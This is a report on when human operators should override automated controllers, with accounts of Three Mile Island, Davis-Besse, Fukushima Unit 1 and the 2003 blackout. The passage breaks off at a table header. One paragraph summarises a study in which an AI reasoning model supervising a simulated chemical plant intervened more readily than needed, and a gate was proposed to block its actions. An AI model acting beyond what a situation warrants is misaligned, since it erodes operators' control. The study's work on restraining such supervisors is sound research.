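# Human override of automated controllers in fast-moving emergencies

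## What an override is and how to judge one

Automatic controllers run most of the equipment in power grids, nuclear reactors and airliners, and much of it in air defence. Human operators do less, but they have the harder job of noticing when a controller is wrong and stepping in. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. The controller acts on a physical process without waiting for a person to work out the action, while the operator monitors it, adjusts its settings and can take over. An operator *overrides* a controller by stopping, reversing or replacing what it is doing, or by rejecting its advice.

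Overrides have saved aircraft and power plants. They have also undone automatic actions that would have prevented an accident, and some accidents happened because nobody overrode the controller in time. Whether an override was a good idea depends on how likely the controller was to be wrong, how much harm each kind of mistake would have done, and how much time there was.

### Supervisory control

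An *intervention* is any manual action during an emergency, and an *override* is an intervention that goes against the controller. An operator can also influence a machine without overriding it, as in *Human-on-the-loop Resilient Control of Inverter-Based Resources* (2026). In that paper, an automatic controller regulates an inverter, the electronic device that connects a solar farm or a battery to the grid, from moment to moment. The operator judges how far the equipment has degraded and passes that judgement to the controller as a parameter. The controller also keeps a coefficient for how much to rely on the operator, and updates it according to how earlier assessments turned out.

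How a person overrides automation depends on its type. Automatic protection acts when a measurement crosses a limit, as when a relay disconnects an overloaded power line or a reactor's safety system starts the emergency pumps. It usually acts before anyone could intervene, so overriding it mostly means blocking it beforehand or undoing it afterwards. Automatic control, such as an autopilot, works continuously, and whoever switches it off immediately takes over the whole task. Automated advice only recommends an action, so overriding it means refusing the recommendation.

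When a system gives advice, much depends on the *default action*, which is what happens if the operator does nothing before time runs out. An operator who responds too slowly has in effect accepted the recommendation if the system proceeds unless vetoed, or refused it if the system waits for consent.

Real installations mix these arrangements. A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission notice describes a reactor whose emergency cooling pumps must switch to another water source when a storage tank runs low. Some valves move automatically, but the operators must still perform more than ten manual actions, and the designers set the tank's alarm level to leave time for them.

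### The four outcomes

In this report, a controller is wrong when leaving it alone would turn out worse than the operator's best alternative. It can follow its program exactly and still be wrong, because a sensor has failed or nobody foresaw the situation. There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the controller is right or wrong and whether the operator overrides it.

| | Operator lets the controller proceed | Operator overrides |
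|---|---|---|
| **Controller right** | Correct acceptance | Harmful override |
| **Controller wrong** | Missed override | Corrective override |

The two bad cells of the table correspond roughly to the older terms *misuse* and *disuse*. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, used *misuse* for overreliance on automation and *disuse* for neglect of it. Both terms describe habits, while the cells describe single events, but misuse tends to produce missed overrides and disuse tends to produce harmful ones. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give the cruise ship Royal Majesty as an example of misuse. Her navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew let her drift off course for 24 hours until she ran aground. Their example of disuse is from paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit the controllers could have brought.

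An operator who is careful and trusts the automation can still make a harmful override if an instrument is wrong. The NRC's guidance on fires in nuclear plants, NUREG-1921 (2012), describes cases where fire damage causes a false reading. One emergency procedure tells operators to stop a set of cooling-water injection pumps if reactor pressure is above 275 pounds per square inch. If the gauges falsely read high, a crew that follows the procedure exactly will cut off cooling to the core. The guidance allows analysts to leave out this case because several redundant gauges would have to fail together, and most American crews train to look for more than one kind of indication before they act. It still includes cases where a single false alarm is enough to make an operator lock out a working pump.

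The table doesn't account for timing. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses a checklist from safety engineering that does. A control action can be missing when it is needed, taken when it isn't needed, taken too late, or kept in force for the wrong length of time. A person who rightly takes a faulty system out of service but puts it back too early makes the last of these mistakes. An override that comes too late to do any good counts as a missed one.

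### The time budget

The *time budget* runs from the first usable sign of trouble to the point after which no action helps. Five things have to fit inside it:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{process}} \le \text{time budget}$$

The last term is the wait for the process to respond, and it can be longer than all the others combined. In an example from the NRC's *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System* (2021), a crew must cool a boiling-water reactor by 250 °F at no more than 100 °F an hour. That takes at least two and a half hours, even if the crew diagnoses the problem instantly.

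The NRC method also subtracts the delay before the instruments show anything. Suppose a component will fail 30 minutes after a leak begins, and the alarm needs 10 minutes to appear. The operators have 20 minutes. Since crews differ and leaks differ, the method treats both the time available and the time required as probability distributions, and calculates the chance $P_t$ that the second exceeds the first. It combines this with $P_c$, the chance that the crew fails for other reasons although the time was sufficient:

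$$P = 1-(1-P_t)(1-P_c)$$

If one crew in five would be too slow, and one in ten would misread the situation even with enough time, the action fails 28% of the time. $P_t$ can be sizeable even when the average margin is comfortable, because slow crews and fast leaks sometimes coincide. People also tend to underestimate how long a task takes. According to experiments cited in the NRC report, having more time than the task needs doesn't in itself make people more accurate, though it does give a crew the chance to notice and repair a mistake.

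Some emergencies leave too little time for any crew to take over. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), a study of automated ships, cites early experiments on inland vessels in which taking control could require more than 20 seconds, even in simplified scenarios. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) concluded that failures that unfold within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, nobody should build the process. For somewhat slower failures, she thought that drilled manual responses might buy time. The ship study instead has the machine buy time by making one cautious manoeuvre while the human works out what is happening.

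According to GlobalSpec, a catalogue of engineering standards, the American nuclear industry standard *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* sets requirements for deciding whether operators may perform a safety action or a protection system must perform it.

### When overriding pays

Suppose there is time. Let $p$ be the probability that the controller is wrong, $L_o$ the loss from overriding a controller that was right, and $L_f$ the loss from following one that was wrong. Overriding costs $(1-p)L_o$ on average and following costs $pL_f$, so the operator should override when

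$$p > \frac{L_o}{L_o+L_f}$$

The threshold is one half if following a wrong controller is as bad as overriding a right one, and one tenth if it is nine times as bad.

Doctors know this formula from Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), where $p$ is the probability that the patient has the disease and the choice is whether to treat. They added the option of running another test first, which makes sense for intermediate values of $p$. An operator can also check first, by looking at a second gauge or telephoning the substation, but this uses up part of the time budget.

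$p$ is the difficult quantity, because controllers in service are rarely wrong. Suppose the controller is wrong in 1% of emergencies, and a warning cue appears in 90% of those and 5% of the others. In 10,000 emergencies, the cue appears in 90 of the 100 where the controller is wrong and in 495 of the 9,900 where it is right. The controller is therefore wrong in 90 of the 585 emergencies where the operator sees the cue, or about 15%. Overriding in response to the cue is worthwhile only if $L_f$ is more than 5.5 times $L_o$.

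*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) has an equivalent rule for people who check AI-assisted work, which makes the structure easier to see. The cue is 18 times as common when the controller is wrong (0.90) as when it is right (0.05). Before the cue, the odds were 99 to 1 that the controller was right, so after the cue they are 99/18 to 1, or 5.5 to 1.

Although this cue is quite good, five out of six warnings are false. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* makes the same point about cars. Collisions are so rare that even a sensitive alarm with a low false-positive rate will mostly go off for nothing. Parasuraman and Riley trace much of the disuse of automation to designers who set alarms without considering how rare the condition is. An operator who has learned to ignore an alarm will also rely too much on the controller that the alarm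 was supposed to check.

If a second, independent cue with the same error rates also appears, $p$ rises from 15% to about 77%, and an override is justified even when $L_f$ is only a third of $L_o$. Two displays that draw on the same broken sensor count as one cue. If there is only one cue to check and it is absent, $p$ falls to about 0.1%, and $L_f$ would have to be about 940 times $L_o$ to justify an override.

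The threshold so far assumes that an override always works. If it succeeds only with probability $s$, the threshold rises to $L_o/(L_o+sL_f)$. In the example, an override with an even chance of success is justified only if $L_f$ is more than 11 times $L_o$. The time budget affects the decision rule through $s$, because a late or clumsy takeover is less likely to succeed.

These calculations are more useful to the people who design a system, write its procedures or judge an operator afterwards, since nobody does them while alarms are sounding. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) applies the same expected-value reasoning to whether a human or an automated system should respond to failures, given the misses and false alarms expected from each.

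AI supervisors can also intervene too readily. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026) tested an AI reasoning model as the supervisor of a simulated chemical process and found that simple alarm-response rules avoided emergency shutdowns just as well. The paper recommends a gate that blocks the model from acting whenever a simulation predicts that the plant will stay within bounds if left alone, instead of relying on prompt instructions to restrain it. With a conservative gate, however, the share of operating time that the system could manage without handing control to a person fell from 100% to 41%.

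### Sensitivity and response bias

An operator who accepts more advice than before might have become better at recognising good advice, or might just have become more agreeable. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that began with people listening for faint signals in noise, separates the two. Let $H$ be the share of right advice that the operator accepts and $F$ the share of wrong advice that the operator accepts, and let $z$ convert a proportion into standard deviations of a normal curve (so $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.9)\approx1.28$). Then

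$$d' = z(H)-z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

*Sensitivity*, $d'$, measures how well the person tells right advice from wrong. *Response bias*, $c$, measures how readily they accept advice of either kind, and a lower value means greater readiness. An operator who rubber-stamps, approving 99% of right advice and 99% of wrong advice, has a $d'$ of zero. Their overall accuracy will still be high if the advice is usually right.

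Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied this framework to the supervision of AI, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, build on it. In their account, an overseer gathers cues until the evidence warrants stepping in. The overseer then needs the authority, the skill and a workable means to do so, because sensitivity is useless without them.

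A higher $d'$ is not automatically safer. Suppose a new display moves operators from $H=0.90$, $F=0.40$ to $H=0.95$, $F=0.45$. Sensitivity rises from about 1.53 to 1.77, but $c$ falls from about −0.51 to −0.76, and the operators accept more of the wrong advice. In 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, harmful overrides drop from 90 to 45, while missed overrides rise from 40 to 45. Total errors fall from 130 to 90, which would be worthwhile in most settings. But if a missed override is more than nine times as bad as a harmful one, the new display makes things worse.

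Bias can also change when accuracy doesn't. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some got no help. Others got recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, with or without explanations, and one group got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say a theme was present. Those with the exploration tools needed about as much as people with no help. They also took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per judgement, compared with 28.9 for people given recommendations without explanations. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but just as much bias. These were lay people doing word puzzles in no danger, so the sizes of the effects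 won't carry over to a control room, but measuring accuracy alone would have missed the change in bias.

If an operator accepts none of the wrong advice, or all of the right advice, $z$ becomes infinite. Researchers usually avoid this by adding half a case to each count, but this correction can change $d'$ noticeably when a study contains only a handful of wrong recommendations.

### Bainbridge's ironies

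An operator's sensitivity and the skill to make an override work come largely from running the process by hand, which automation takes away. This is Bainbridge's central argument, which she wrote with chemical plants and flight decks in mind. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks, including the rare emergencies nobody could specify in advance.

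Those emergencies demand more skill than ordinary operation, but the operator now has less than before. An experienced process operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, making the output swing around its target. Manual skill decays without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching a screen may control the plant like a novice and be unable to tell whether the fault or his own handling is causing the swings.

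The operator also lacks knowledge of the plant's present state. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come in fifteen minutes to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over from an automatic system immediately must act on what the panel shows at that moment.

Monitoring is no easier. Even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can alert them to problems, but somebody still has to notice when the alarms fail. A good controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, until the trend is beyond control. If the computer makes decisions faster than a person can and uses more variables, the person cannot check those decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Yet the designers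 installed the computer because they didn't think human judgement was adequate. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) finds the same difficulty with AI, because developers build many of these systems to outdo human experts and lawmakers then ask humans to catch the systems' errors.

Bainbridge recommended that operators regularly control the system by hand, or practice on a simulator if that isn't possible. She also recommended teaching them general strategies, because a simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined. The most reliable systems, which hardly ever need a human to step in, may therefore need the most spending on training.

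Her paper is a short argument that draws on other people's studies and occasional anecdotes (operators at one plant switched to manual on the night shift unless managers were present). She doesn't measure how much skill people lose, or how fast. Some of the studies she cites also favour automation. In a cockpit simulator, pilots with a complex workload did better with an autopilot than without one. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* also reports mixed results, including cases in which operators caught the machine's errors. So the ironies give reasons to expect a low $d'$ and a low $s$ in people who only watch, but don't establish that these people are useless.

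### What incident reports leave out

Much of the evidence on overrides in real emergencies comes from accident investigations, which overrepresent failures. Suppose controllers go wrong in 100 emergencies and operators override them correctly in 90. Those 90 plants keep running, with perhaps a note in a shift log explaining why. The other ten are damaged, and each gets an inquiry. Anyone who reads only the inquiries will find that the operators failed every time. Cases where operators were right to leave the controller alone are even less likely to be recorded, because nobody intervened and nothing went wrong. Bainbridge found a similar problem with data on designers' errors. People who had collected figures were reluctant to publish them, partly because some kinds of error are reported more readily than others and partly because people disagree about where an error began.

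A collection of incidents can show how overrides go wrong, sometimes in great detail, but it cannot show how often they do.

Hindsight also distorts an investigator's judgment, because the warning that mattered stands out to someone who knows the outcome. In the worked example, that warning was one of 585 identical ones, 495 of which were false alarms. Even if the plant burned down, an operator who saw the warning and let the controller run may have made a reasonable choice, depending on the losses at stake.

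If, instead, following a wrong controller does ten times as much harm as overriding a right one, an operator should override at every cue. Over the 10,000 emergencies, that policy yields 90 corrective overrides and 495 harmful ones. It is still correct, because the 90 corrective overrides prevent as much harm as 900 harmful ones would cause. An auditor who looked only at outcomes would conclude that the operators were far too ready to override.

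Experiments avoid the selection problem because the researcher decides how often the machine is wrong and counts every trial. But researchers usually make the machine wrong far more often than any controller in service would be. Benk and Miller's simulated AI erred in three cases out of ten, and people who have just watched a machine fail that often will not treat it like one that has run for years without a fault.

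## Three Mile Island, 1979: operators cut back the automatic emergency cooling

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, emergency pumps at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania started automatically because the reactor was losing water. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut the pumps back, and about half the core melted.

Two investigations reconstructed the night in detail. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny, a mathematician, reported in October 1979, and an inquiry for the NRC led by Mitchell Rogovin, a lawyer, reported in early 1980.

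The reactor heated water under such high pressure that it stayed liquid at around 600 °F. This water carried heat from the core to two steam generators, where a separate supply of water boiled to drive the turbine. A tank called the pressuriser, part water and part steam, held the pressure steady. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *An extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979) compares the principle to a pressure cooker and explains that operators learned to watch the pressuriser's water level closely because a high enough level meant there was enough water. The reactor vessel had no level gauge.

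If the pressure in the pressuriser rose too high, a relief valve on top of it opened automatically, letting steam out into a drain tank. If the relief valve failed to close again, the operators could shut a second valve in the same line, the block valve, from the control room.

### The first two and a half hours

Workers were trying to clear a blockage in the polishers, which clean the water on the turbine side, when the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped. With less heat leaving the reactor, its pressure rose. The relief valve opened after three seconds, and the control rods dropped into the core after eight seconds and stopped the chain reaction. The core still needed cooling because the radioactive products of fission keep giving off *decay heat*, which starts at about 6% of full power and falls to about 1% over a couple of hours.

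At 13 seconds the pressure had dropped far enough that the relief valve should have closed. Its control circuit switched off and a lamp on the panel went out, but the valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

Meanwhile, backup pumps for the steam generators had started, but someone had left valves shut in both their lines. The crew took eight minutes to discover this, and by then the steam generators had boiled dry.

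Just over two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure triggered *high-pressure injection*, the part of the emergency cooling system that can force water into a reactor still under pressure. It delivered about 1,000 gallons a minute. Two and a half minutes later Edward Frederick, one of the operators at the panel, shut off one pump and throttled the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The crew also began draining water through the line they normally used to lower the water level.

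The water in the reactor began to boil five and a half minutes into the accident. For more than an hour, the four main coolant pumps kept the core cool by pumping a mixture of water and steam through it. But the share of steam grew, and the pumps shook violently. The operators turned off two pumps at 73 minutes and the other two at 100 minutes to prevent damage to them. The steam and water then separated, and the top of the core was soon above the water.

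Brian Mehler, a shift supervisor arriving for the morning, suspected the relief valve was leaking and had the block valve closed at 6:22, which stopped the leak. The crew did not restore full injection for most of another hour, and the Kemeny commission could not explain the delay. Rogovin's inquiry calculated that if the block valve had stayed open for another 30 to 60 minutes, much of the fuel would have begun to melt. Engineers who examined the core in the 1980s found that much of the fuel had melted even though the valve was closed when it was.

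The operators made a harmful override four and a half minutes into the accident, when they cut back the emergency cooling. They also missed a needed override for more than two hours, while the relief valve stayed open. The missed override is why the cutback did so much damage, since much less injection could have kept the reactor cool with the valve shut.

### Why cutting back the pumps looked right

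The water level in the pressuriser was rising fast. In most leaks it would have fallen, but this leak was at the top of the pressuriser, so water flowed towards the hole. Once the water in the reactor began to boil, the steam pushed still more water into the pressuriser. The gauge measured the pressuriser's level correctly, but that level was no longer a useful guide to how much water surrounded the core.

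The operators had been strongly warned in training against letting the system "go solid", which means filling the pressuriser completely. Water barely compresses, unlike steam, so in a solid system a small change in temperature can cause a large swing in pressure and perhaps break a pipe. Frederick told the Kemeny commission that the rapid rise in the pressuriser level had convinced him that injection was excessive and the system would soon be solid. The written procedure for a loss of coolant didn't help, because it listed falling pressure and a falling pressuriser level together as symptoms, and the crew saw only the falling pressure.

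The relief valve's indicator lamp was lit when the control circuit held the valve open and dark when the circuit released it, whether or not the valve had moved. The company had installed the lamp after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. A dark lamp was equally likely whether the valve had closed or stuck open, so it should not have changed anyone's estimate of which had happened, but the crew took it to mean that the valve had closed.

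More than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell far behind. Craig Faust, the other operator at the panel, told the commission that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away.

### The readings that did not fit

There was plenty of evidence against the crew's picture of events.

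- The pressure was falling while the pressuriser level rose. An overfilled system would normally have rising pressure.
- The pressure and temperature readings, compared with a steam table, showed that the water had reached its boiling point. No instrument in the control room made the comparison, and the operators did not make it themselves.
- The pipe downstream of the relief valve reached 285 °F. One procedure gave 200 °F as a sign of an open valve.
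- Eleven minutes into the accident, an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the containment building, which encloses the reactor.
- At 15 minutes the drain tank's safety disc burst. The tank's gauges were on a panel behind the main console.
- At about 20 minutes the neutron detectors beside the core began to read higher than they should have after a shutdown, because steam in place of water lets more neutrons through.

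The crew had an explanation for the hot pipe. The relief valve or one near it had been leaking slightly for weeks, so the pipe usually ran at close to 200 °F, and everyone knew that the relief valve had opened at the start. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, attributed the reading to heat left over from that opening. This explanation was reasonable at five minutes, less so at thirty, and hard to defend by the end of the second hour. By then there were several other signs of a leak, including water in the sump, which residual heat in the pipe could not explain.

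Mehler looked at the same panel as everyone else but came to the right conclusion within minutes of arriving, perhaps because he hadn't spent two hours explaining the readings away.

The crew had a long time to act compared with operators in other fast-moving emergencies. Frederick made his decision in a rush, but the crew could have reversed it later. Restoring full injection at any point in about the first hour and a half would probably have kept the core covered. The crew didn't do so because they had misdiagnosed the problem, and more time would have helped only if someone with a different diagnosis had joined them.

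### Davis-Besse, eighteen months earlier

Another crew had faced almost the same situation on 24 September 1977, when the relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a six-month-old Ohio plant whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. According to the NRC record, a false signal in the system controlling the steam and feedwater lines started the event, and the valve failed because a relay was missing from its control circuit.

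According to *A Little Background*, an account by the nuclear power advocate Devanney, the Davis-Besse operators shut down the reactor by hand after about two minutes, and high-pressure injection started automatically after about three. The pressuriser level then rose quickly, and the operators cut off the injection, as the Three Mile Island operators did.

| | Davis-Besse, 1977 | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
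|---|---|---|
| Power at the start | 9% | 97% |
| Injection starts automatically | about 3 minutes | about 2 minutes |
| Operators cut injection back | yes, within minutes | yes, at about 4½ minutes |
| Block valve closed | about 20 minutes | 2 hours 22 minutes |
| Who identified the leak | the crew on duty | a supervisor from the next shift |
| Damage to the core | none | about half melted |

The operators at Davis-Besse made the same harmful override, but they recovered because they worked out that the relief valve was open while there was still plenty of water left. They also had far less heat to remove. Decay heat depends on how hard a reactor has been running, so a reactor at 9% power leaves roughly a tenth as much as one at 97%, and a new plant that has run little leaves less still. Finding the open valve after twenty minutes would probably have been soon enough at Three Mile Island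 too, but the crew there took longer and did not have low decay heat to protect the reactor in the meantime.

Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse that night, later wrote about both events. In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, he accepts that the Three Mile Island accident would have been trivial if the operators had left injection on, but he objects to calling it operator error. He thinks the operators had been trained to cut injection when they saw those symptoms, and that poor procedures and tunnel vision made things worse. He also thinks the investigators understood this and chose not to pursue it.

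He has an obvious interest in the question because he supervised the same mistake, but two crews at different plants responding the same way is good evidence for his view. The last part of his complaint is harder to accept. The Kemeny commission did call the operators' actions the main factor that turned an incident into a serious accident, but it also blamed their training, confusing procedures, the control room and the industry's failure to learn from earlier events. The disagreement is mostly about which of these to call the cause.

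There were other warnings besides Davis-Besse. The commission counted eleven earlier relief valve failures at Babcock & Wilcox plants, nine of which left the valve open.

Engineers at the company saw what had nearly happened. Joseph Kelly wrote a memo in November 1977 asking for clearer guidance to operators. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who led the analysis of emergency cooling, warned that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core. He proposed that operators leave injection running until the water was safely below its boiling point. The department that would have sent this advice to customers worried that it would make reactors go solid, and asked another group for a ruling, which it had still not received in March 1979. The NRC had also looked into Davis-Besse, but did not warn other plants about how the operators had responded.

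The NRC record lists the event as an equipment failure, with "Valve" as the component and the missing relay as the cause. A utility searching such records for mistakes its own operators might make would therefore have had little reason to examine this one.

### Conditions for stopping injection

In April 1979 the NRC ordered plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors to stop relying on pressuriser level alone. Operators could stop high-pressure injection only if the low-pressure emergency pumps had been running steadily at a high flow for 20 minutes, or if high-pressure injection had run for 20 minutes and the reactor's water was at least 50 °F below its boiling point. If that margin later fell below 50 °F, they had to restart high-pressure injection.

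At 1,000 pounds per square inch, water boils at about 545 °F, so the temperature requirement would have limited the hottest water in the loop to 495 °F. Frederick cut the pumps back after two and a half minutes, when the water was a minute away from boiling, which would have violated both the time and temperature requirements. He could have applied them without knowing there was a leak.

Later procedures for other pressurised water reactors commonly require four things before operators stop injection: a margin between the coolant's temperature and its boiling point, a working steam generator or other way to remove heat, stable or rising pressure, and enough water in the pressuriser. The pressuriser level alone is no longer enough reason to stop injection.

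*Symptom-based procedures*, which the industry adopted over the following years, apply the same idea. Older emergency procedures were written for particular accidents, so the crew had to identify the accident before it could choose the right procedure. Under the new ones, the crew first checks whether the chain reaction has stopped, whether water is covering and cooling the core, and whether the heat has somewhere to go. It then restores whichever function is failing and can look for the cause afterwards.

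These procedures can still fail if the gauges are wrong, as in the NRC's fire example. A flat ban on stopping injection would also be dangerous. If a false signal starts the pumps, leaving them on fills the pressuriser and can force water out through the relief valve. Too much cold water at high pressure can also strain the reactor vessel. The April order therefore still allowed operators to override a safety system if leaving it running would make the plant unsafe.

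The NRC also required plants to install indicators showing whether relief valves were actually open, and instruments showing how close the water was to boiling. Simulator studies have since tested how nuclear crews use such displays. According to NRC's *Issue 70 PORV and Block Valve Reliability*, plants also had to ensure that their block valves could close if a relief valve stuck open.

Each shift also got a *shift technical adviser*, who had engineering training and would assess the plant without operating the controls. The role was meant to make someone like Mehler available from the start. The original requirement let the adviser be up to ten minutes away, which would have been too late to influence Frederick's decision but early enough to find the open valve. The NRC checked on the advisers again after Davis-Besse lost all feedwater in 1985. According to the NRC's *Issue 125 Davis-Besse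 Loss of All Feedwater Event*, staff found them in the control room or immediately available at most plants and followed up deficiencies at three.

### Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1: is the lesson never to override?

A simpler lesson would be that operators should never override a safety system. Operators at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan stopped one on 11 March 2011, about half an hour before a tsunami disabled the plant.

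Unit 1 had an *isolation condenser*. Steam from the reactor rises into tubes inside a tank of water, condenses, and runs back to the reactor by gravity. The condenser can remove decay heat without alternating-current power, as the American Nuclear Society's *Fukushima Appendix A* explains, but its valves must be open.

According to TEPCO, the plant's owner, 24 operators were in the control room for Units 1 and 2 when the earthquake struck at 14:46. They waited for the shaking to stop and began the normal shutdown procedure. The site had lost its outside power, but its diesel generators had started within about a minute. The condenser started automatically at 14:52.

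The condenser cooled the reactor very quickly. By 15:03 the pressure had fallen to about 4 megapascals, according to a timeline from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the operators closed valves to stop the condenser. The rule they followed limited cooling to 55 °C an hour, to protect the reactor vessel from thermal stress. Water boils at about 286 °C at 7 megapascals, roughly the starting pressure, and at about 250 °C at 4 megapascals, so the reactor had cooled by about 36 °C in eleven minutes. The operators then ran one of the condenser's two trains on and off to hold the pressure between 6 and 7 megapascals. That train happened to be off when the tsunami knocked out the power at about 15:37.

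The Japan Times' *Reactor worker error comes to light* (May 2011) reported that the condenser at Fukushima had been down for about three hours, and that this could have contributed to the meltdown. On that account, the accident would resemble Three Mile Island, where operators cut back the automatic emergency cooling. But most of the three hours came after the tsunami, when the operators had no working instruments and did not know whether the condenser was running.

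The loss of direct-current power triggered a protective circuit designed to isolate the condenser if one of its pipes broke. Some power for the indicator lamps came back that evening, and TEPCO reports that the operators found two valves outside the containment, 2A and 3A, closed. They had closed 3A themselves but left 2A open, so the protective circuit had presumably closed 2A. It would probably have closed 3A as well if they had left that open too. Leaving the condenser running at 15:03 would have made the reactor somewhat cooler when the wave arrived, but might not have kept the condenser working afterwards.

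The operators opened both valves at 18:18 and saw steam, a sign that the condenser was working. The steam soon stopped. They suspected that the circuit had also shut two valves inside the containment, where they could not check, and they feared that the tank had run out of water. They closed 3A again at 18:25. TEPCO found the tank about 65% full that October.

The official inquiries mostly accepted the operators' first decision, to stop the condenser before the tsunami. The government's Investigation Committee examined alarm printouts, recorder charts and operators' logbooks for *The Damage and Accident Responses at the Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, and did not fault the operators for that decision. It criticized the response in the hours afterwards, when managers believed the condenser was working. None of the operators had ever used the condenser in a real emergency, and they had little training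 in how it behaved without power.

The Japanese parliament's separate commission also considered the early shutdown reasonable, but doubted TEPCO's explanation. Operators told the commission they had wanted to find out whether a leak was causing the pressure drop, and the commission thought the earthquake might have broken a small pipe. Japan's nuclear regulator, the NRA, later examined the possible leak and the condenser, and found no sign of a significant leak before the tsunami. A working group described by the Science Council of Japan (2017) examined the same two questions.

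There was also a dispute over how much time the crew had. According to a newspaper report, an analysis by the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, a government body, found that starting the condenser within an hour of the tsunami would have prevented the meltdown. TEPCO (2011) contested the report. If the report is right, the crew had until about 16:37, more than an hour and a half before the lamps came back on.

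A ban on overriding safety systems would have kept the condenser running at 15:03. The ban would also have forbidden the attempt to restart the condenser at 18:18, because another safety system had closed the valves.

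## The North American blackout of 2003: silent alarms and load that nobody shed

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, the Ohio electricity company FirstEnergy lost three major power lines in 36 minutes, and its control room received no alarm for any of them. Less than half an hour after the third, automatic relays began disconnecting lines and generators across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. Within seven minutes tens of millions of people had no electricity.

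The operators in Ohio needed to notice the trouble and order *load shedding*, which means deliberately cutting off some customers to save the rest. They had nothing to override, unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, who did harm by working against an automatic system. But the Ohio operators' alarm software had stopped, and for about an hour and a half they took its silence as a sign that all was well. Missing a problem because the automation did not flag it is called an *omission error*.

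The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructed the afternoon from telephone transcripts, computer logs and simulations.

### The tools in a grid control room

When a power line goes out of service, the electricity it was carrying shifts at once to other lines. Operators therefore need to know which lines are overloaded and which would be after the next failure. They rely on several systems, each of which depends on the one before.

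- *Telemetry* brings in voltages, power flows and the positions of circuit breakers, typically every few seconds. Operators can also use it to open or close a breaker remotely.
- The *alarm processor* checks these data and alerts the operators when a breaker opens or a measurement crosses a limit.
- The *state estimator* fits the measurements to a mathematical model of the network and calculates voltages and flows throughout it. If the model includes a line that is actually out of service, the calculation may fail.
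- *Contingency analysis* starts from that estimate, removes one line or generator at a time in simulation, and lists what would overload.

The grid is supposed to survive the loss of any single component, a rule known as N-1. In 2003, operators had 30 minutes after a loss to get the grid ready to survive another.

Load shedding is the last resort. Operators can order it, or relays can do it automatically when an area's voltage falls too low or when the grid's frequency drops because demand exceeds generation. Northern Ohio had some automatic shedding for low frequency but none for low voltage.

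### From the last alarm to the last line

A large generator near Cleveland, Eastlake 5, shut down at 13:31, so the city had to draw more power from elsewhere over transmission lines. FirstEnergy didn't run a contingency analysis afterwards. The grid was still within its limits, but close to them.

The last valid alarm arrived at 14:14. The alarm program then stalled, though the telemetry kept working. At 14:41 the server running the program failed, and its software, including the stalled program, moved automatically to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Both failures sent automatic pages to FirstEnergy's computer staff, who had restarted the main server by 15:08. Their diagnostics showed every process running, but the alarms had not come back, and the staff didn't ask the operators whether they had.

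Meanwhile, three 345-kilovolt lines failed after touching trees that had grown too tall beneath them. Harding–Chamberlin failed at 15:05 while carrying less than half its rated load, followed by Hanna–Juniper at 15:32 and Star–South Canton at 15:41. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines, including the 138-kilovolt network, where sixteen lines eventually failed. At 16:05:57 relays disconnected Sammis–Star, the last 345-kilovolt path from eastern Ohio into the north of the state, and the wider cascade began.

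The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) should have caught what FirstEnergy missed. It was the region's *reliability coordinator*, responsible for watching over the grids of many companies. Its state estimator began giving bad results at 12:15. An analyst fixed the fault and ran the program by hand, but forgot to switch its automatic five-minute cycle back on and went to lunch. When staff restarted the cycle at about 14:40, the program failed again because its model still included a line in southern Ohio that had gone out at 14:02. It did not produce another good contingency analysis until 15:41, the minute FirstEnergy lost its third line.

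### What callers told the operators

FirstEnergy's operators heard about the failures by telephone. Many of the calls came from American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring company that owned the other end of the Star–South Canton line, and from the Perry nuclear plant near Cleveland. PJM, the reliability coordinator to the east, also called.

| Time | What the caller reported | What FirstEnergy's operators made of it |
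|---|---|---|
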